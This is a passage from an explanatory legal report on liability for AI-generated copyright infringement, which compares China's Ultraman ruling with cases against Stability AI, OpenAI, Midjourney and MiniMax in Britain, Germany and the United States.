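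The courts also considered different conduct when assessing fault. The summary of the voice case describes how each company obtained the voice, whereas the Guangzhou court examined what the provider had built on its own website. To prepare for both kinds of scrutiny, a provider that relies on another firm's model would be wise to keep the supply contract and run a working complaint channel.

### What companies did and what lawyers told them to do

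Law firms quickly turned the judgment into checklists. Kangxin's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision On AIGC Copyright Infringement* (2024) advised providers to filter keywords, display notices and improve their complaint channels. It also advised them to remove the disputed material from the training database, which the Guangzhou court had refused to order. In April 2026 Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng of the law firm Han Kun advised companies to check their training data against the 2025 standard, which they consider stricter than the courts because it generally requires authorisation.

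Companies' actual practices are harder to find out. The defendant in Guangzhou argued that it had disabled the relevant link and told users about the importance of intellectual property, according to Kangxin, but the court was not satisfied with its warnings. Cai and Qiu report that the platform in the Medusa case had a reporting button on its model pages, reviewed LoRA models before publication, blocked obviously illegal content and removed the infringing material promptly after notice. Those measures helped it avoid liability on appeal. In November 2026 Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Shanghai district court that first heard the case, told companies that a platform need not pay compensation if it acts promptly on a notice, Shanghai Observer reported. Sites that host users' models can rely on that advice more safely than sites like Tab.

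Li Qiangzhi (2025), of a state research institute for the telecommunications industry, wrote that some leading companies had developed good labelling practices, but didn't name them. In a dispute in the Beijing collection, one platform enforced its rules too eagerly. Its software classified a user's short post about learning to drive as unlabelled AI text, and the platform hid the post and barred the user from posting for a day. The court found a breach of contract because the platform couldn't adequately explain how it had reached that conclusion.

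The best-documented change at a named company is ByteDance's. It released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and an AI-generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon went viral. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and on 16 February ByteDance promised to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property, according to Reuters' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool* (2026). The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) pointed out that ByteDance did not explain what it would change.

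Four other studios also sent letters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major American studios, then sent its own, demanding "far more than general statements" (Axios, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026). ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. On 17 August the two sides announced a memorandum of understanding (Chen, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, 2026). It covers both Seedance and the image model Seedream, but the Chinese technology site IT168 noted that the parties still had to settle details such as licensing, monitoring and disputes.

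None of this shows how many Chinese image generators now refuse to draw Ultraman. SCLA enforces its rights in court, but another company's generator could just as well refuse because of a general filter for famous characters.

### Whether the ruling caused the change

The dates suggest that the Guangzhou ruling did not play a large part in creating the duties. The Interim Measures had been in force for almost six months when the court applied them. SAC/TC260, the standards committee, released its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) on 11 October 2023, more than two months before SCLA typed its prompts into Tab. The ruling could still have influenced the final text, which came out three weeks after it. But the addition that CSET's translators singled out was a clause on the security of hardware and software supplies, which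 is unrelated to the Ultraman case.

A 2025 draft industry guide on AI and intellectual property likewise lists statutes, the Interim Measures and the rules on synthetic media as its basis. It does not list the ruling, but Chinese standards normally cite legislation rather than judgments, so the omission is only weak evidence that the drafters ignored it.

Regulators can also put more pressure on companies than a court that awards 10,000 yuan. A recent campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China led to the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). That figure covers many kinds of violations, and the report doesn't single out copyright. A provider that fears removal has enough reason to add labels and a complaint channel, even if it doesn't know about the Ultraman case.

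The studios' complaints are the obvious cause of ByteDance's response. The company made its first promise within days of Disney's letter, and TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) links the later safeguards to the same dispute. The Chinese rulings may have made the studios' threats more credible by showing that ByteDance could also lose in Chinese courts, but the news reports attribute its response to pressure from the studios.

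The ruling more plausibly had two narrower effects. It showed that a copyright owner could use a provider's neglect of regulatory duties to win compensation, which gave owners a reason to check for complaint channels and warnings before suing. It also ordered a provider to keep a particular character out of its service's output, and the technical standards still contain no equivalent requirement. A provider that blocks Ultraman specifically, rather than famous characters in general, is therefore more likely to be responding to SCLA's lawsuits than to the regulator.

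## How courts in Britain, the United States and Germany have approached the same questions

Courts in London and Munich decided AI copyright cases a week apart in November 2025, and Hollywood studios are suing two AI companies in California over characters as famous as Ultraman. Like the Guangzhou court, both European courts held the AI company, not the user, responsible for infringing output. But they relied on the company's control over how it trained its model, whereas the operator of Tab, the defendant in Guangzhou, had not trained a model.

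### How commentators abroad read the ruling

Marianna Foerg, of the law firm Potter Clarkson and King's College London, wrote the Wolters Kluwer blog post on Ultraman in September 2024, before the English High Court had decided Getty Images v. Stability AI. Foerg contrasted Getty's claim, which concerned the pictures used to train a model, with SCLA's, which concerned the pictures a model generated. Foerg welcomed the ruling as a lesson for providers everywhere but left open whether other countries would follow it.

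Foerg also describes the Interim Measures as effectively China's counterpart to the EU AI Act. Both regulate how companies run AI services, but the Guangzhou court also used the Measures to judge fault in a private copyright suit. A court in a country without such rules would need another basis for finding fault.

Wu Nan, of Nihon University in Tokyo, finds two routes to liability in Japanese law. One is the karaoke doctrine, which Japan's Supreme Court established in 1988 in a case about a bar where customers sang. Under the doctrine, a business is treated as the infringer if it manages other people's use of a work and profits from it. Wu argues that Tab's operator managed its users' image generation, as its keyword filter showed, and profited from memberships. Both points are open to question, because the defendant denied ever collecting a fee and added the filter only after SCLA sued.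 Under Wu's reasoning, a company's attempt to stop infringement would count as evidence against it.

The other route is the Tokyo District Court's 2007 decision on MYUTA, a service that let people copy music from their CDs to their phones through the company's server. The court weighed all the circumstances, including who ran the server and who designed the software, and held that the company did the copying. Wu thinks the same approach would cover Tab. The duty of care would then be only one factor, so a careful provider might still infringe.

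Wu's doubts about the access finding matter most in less obvious cases. A user who refines a picture over many prompts may accidentally produce something similar to an existing work, and the Guangzhou court's reasoning could make that an infringement. Wu calls that outcome clearly unreasonable and fears it would deter people from creating with AI.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

The Guangzhou court never had to examine the model behind Tab. The London and Munich courts each examined one, and they reached different conclusions.

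In 2023, the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion. It alleged that Stability had copied millions of Getty's pictures for training, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned its claims over training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Stability had also blocked the prompts that produced Getty's example outputs, so an order against those outputs would have added little. Getty's database claim ended along with the others.

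That left a claim for secondary infringement, which in English law includes importing or dealing in an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted, CMS reports, that an AI model can in principle be an "article" even though it is intangible. But she ruled that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy.

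Getty has taken that point to the Court of Appeal, after the High Court gave it permission to appeal on secondary infringement (Jewson 2025, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). English law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty argues that Stability copied its pictures to make the model, so it shouldn't matter whether the model still contains a copy. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid English copyright law by training a model abroad. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

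In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, in case 42 O 14139/24, the Munich Regional Court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself copying. The court found that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover this, because the exception permits copying in order to analyse works and a model that keeps the lyrics does more than analyse them.

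Different findings of fact help to reconcile the two judgments. The English judge found that Stable Diffusion held no copies of Getty's photographs, whereas the Munich court inferred from ChatGPT's answers that the model held the lyrics. A model that draws Ultraman Tiga's chest armour whenever someone asks for Ultraman is closer to the Munich facts, and the Munich court would probably have treated it as a copy. The Shanghai court in the Medusa case took a position between the two, counting training as copying only once the model produced something substantially similar.

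The EU's highest court could change how German courts decide such cases, because German copyright law implements EU directives. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Blaming the user

A Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs because they typed the prompts, which is AI companies' most common defence to claims over outputs. It held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and the model determined what the answers contained. OpenAI had also chosen the training data, designed the model and run the service.

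The London court reached a similar result on Getty's trade mark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a distorted Getty or iStock watermark. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge found infringement in a small number of cases and held Stability responsible, rather than the person who wrote the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data. The legal tests for trade mark and copyright infringement differ, so the finding is only weak evidence of how an English judge might have decided the copyright claim over outputs, which Getty dropped.

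Both courts declined to treat the user as the infringer, which supports the Guangzhou result. But their reasons, like those of the Shanghai court in the Medusa case, point to the unnamed developer rather than to Tab's operator. The Guangzhou ruling is therefore more unusual than it would appear from a list of rulings against AI companies.

No American court has yet decided the question for image generators. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator, in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their complaint alleges direct and secondary infringement, and secondary infringement in American law includes what Chinese lawyers call contributory infringement. Warner Bros. later brought its own suit, which the court has joined to theirs. The studios object to Midjourney's training on their characters as well as to the pictures it delivers to subscribers.

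In its answer to Disney and Universal's complaint, Midjourney claims fair use and blames its users, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). It compares training to the way people learn to draw by practising techniques, and points out that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. Those subscriptions might embarrass the studios, but they don't give Midjourney a licence to sell images of characters such as Spider-Man.

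The studios have a good reply to the argument that users do the copying. *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney* reports their allegation that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced a picture that included Spider-Man. It is hard to argue that a user who never asked for Spider-Man is the one who copied him. SCLA had no such example, because all three of its known prompts named Ultraman.

Midjourney also asked the court to make the studios disclose prompts that had not generated material used in the complaint. The court refused on 15 June 2026, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Many failed prompts could have helped Midjourney argue that ordinary users rarely get infringing pictures.

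### Carelessness and encouragement

The Guangzhou court required fault only for compensation, not for its order to stop infringing. German copyright law works the same way, and the Munich court found OpenAI at least negligent. In the United States, direct infringement requires no fault, though a wilful infringer may have to pay much more. The Guangzhou court's separation of infringement from fault was therefore conventional, but it was unusual in basing its finding of fault on the lack of a complaint channel, warning and label.

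Secondary liability differs more between countries. The Hangzhou court held a platform liable because the platform had not taken reasonable care over what its users published. American copyright owners can no longer rely on a similar argument. The US Supreme Court ruled in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment in March 2026 that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy merely because it knew of the piracy and kept serving them. The provider must have intended the infringement, which can be shown, for example, by evidence that it encouraged it.

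AI companies soon relied on the Cox decision. By August 2026 OpenAI had defeated contributory infringement claims from news publishers, and a New York judge had refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new ones against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). In July Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory claim, arguing that a service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that Cox does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

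PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in October. The direct infringement claim will continue even if Midjourney wins the motion. That claim is more important to the studios after *Cox*, because they can no longer rely instead on showing that Midjourney was careless. An American plaintiff in the SCLA's position would have good reason to argue, as the SCLA did, that the provider itself does the copying.

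The suit against MiniMax gives an example of alleged encouragement to infringe. The Shanghai company markets its video and image generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that it advertised Hailuo with their characters on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, paid Instagram users to do the same, and kept offering the service after the studios sent it a letter documenting the infringement.

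On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge found the direct claim plausible because examples generated by the studios' lawyers showed that Hailuo readily produced infringing images. The judge found the advertising enough to support the contributory claim. The judge also found that the Chinese company could be sued in California because it had applied to register MINIMAX as an American trade mark.

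These findings concern the studios' allegations and do not establish what MiniMax did. They still matter to Chinese providers, which can be sued in California even if they follow every Chinese rule on labels and complaint channels.

### The remedies and the limits of the comparison

| Case | What the plaintiff challenged | Who infringed | Role of fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLA v. Tab's operator (Guangzhou, 2024) | Output | Provider using another firm's model | Needed for compensation | Order to stop; 10,000 yuan |
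| Getty v. Stability AI (London, 2025) | Model and watermarks, after dropping training and output claims | No one in copyright; developer for a few watermarks | Knowledge needed for the copyright claim | None in copyright; appeal pending |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, 2025) | Model and output | Developer, not user | Needed for damages | Order to stop, disclosure, and damages in an amount still to be set |
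| Studios v. Midjourney (Los Angeles) | Training and output | Disputed: developer or users | Intent needed for the contributory claim | None yet |
| Studios v. MiniMax (Los Angeles) | Training and output | Allegedly the developer | Intent needed for the contributory claim | None yet |

The studios want up to $150,000 from MiniMax for each work infringed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*. That is about a hundred times what SCLA received for its whole case. The difference is reason enough for a studio to sue a Shanghai company in California, although the studio may find an American award hard to collect in China.

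Money also explains part of the difference in speed. A small website had little reason to fight hard over 300,000 yuan, and the Guangzhou court decided the case in about a month without seeing a training set. Midjourney has been in litigation since June 2025. On 29 September 2026 the US court approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios can then check whether Midjourney trained on images of Darth Vader, whereas SCLA had to infer from Ultraman's fame that the character was in the training data.

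An English court could still hold a website liable for generating Ultraman, as the Guangzhou court did, because the Getty judgment did not decide Getty's main copyright claims. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that the judge stressed she could decide only the "diminished" case that remained. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she later had wording added to the court's order to record that Getty had withdrawn those claims at the very end of the trial and that she had not ruled on them.

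The American cases may also depend on whether a generated picture is fair use, a question nobody raised in Guangzhou. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that outputs differ from the originals and from each other, so studios may have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, whereas the Guangzhou court had only ten pictures to compare. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer interviewed for the article, argued that a generated picture may be only a draft that the user goes on to change.
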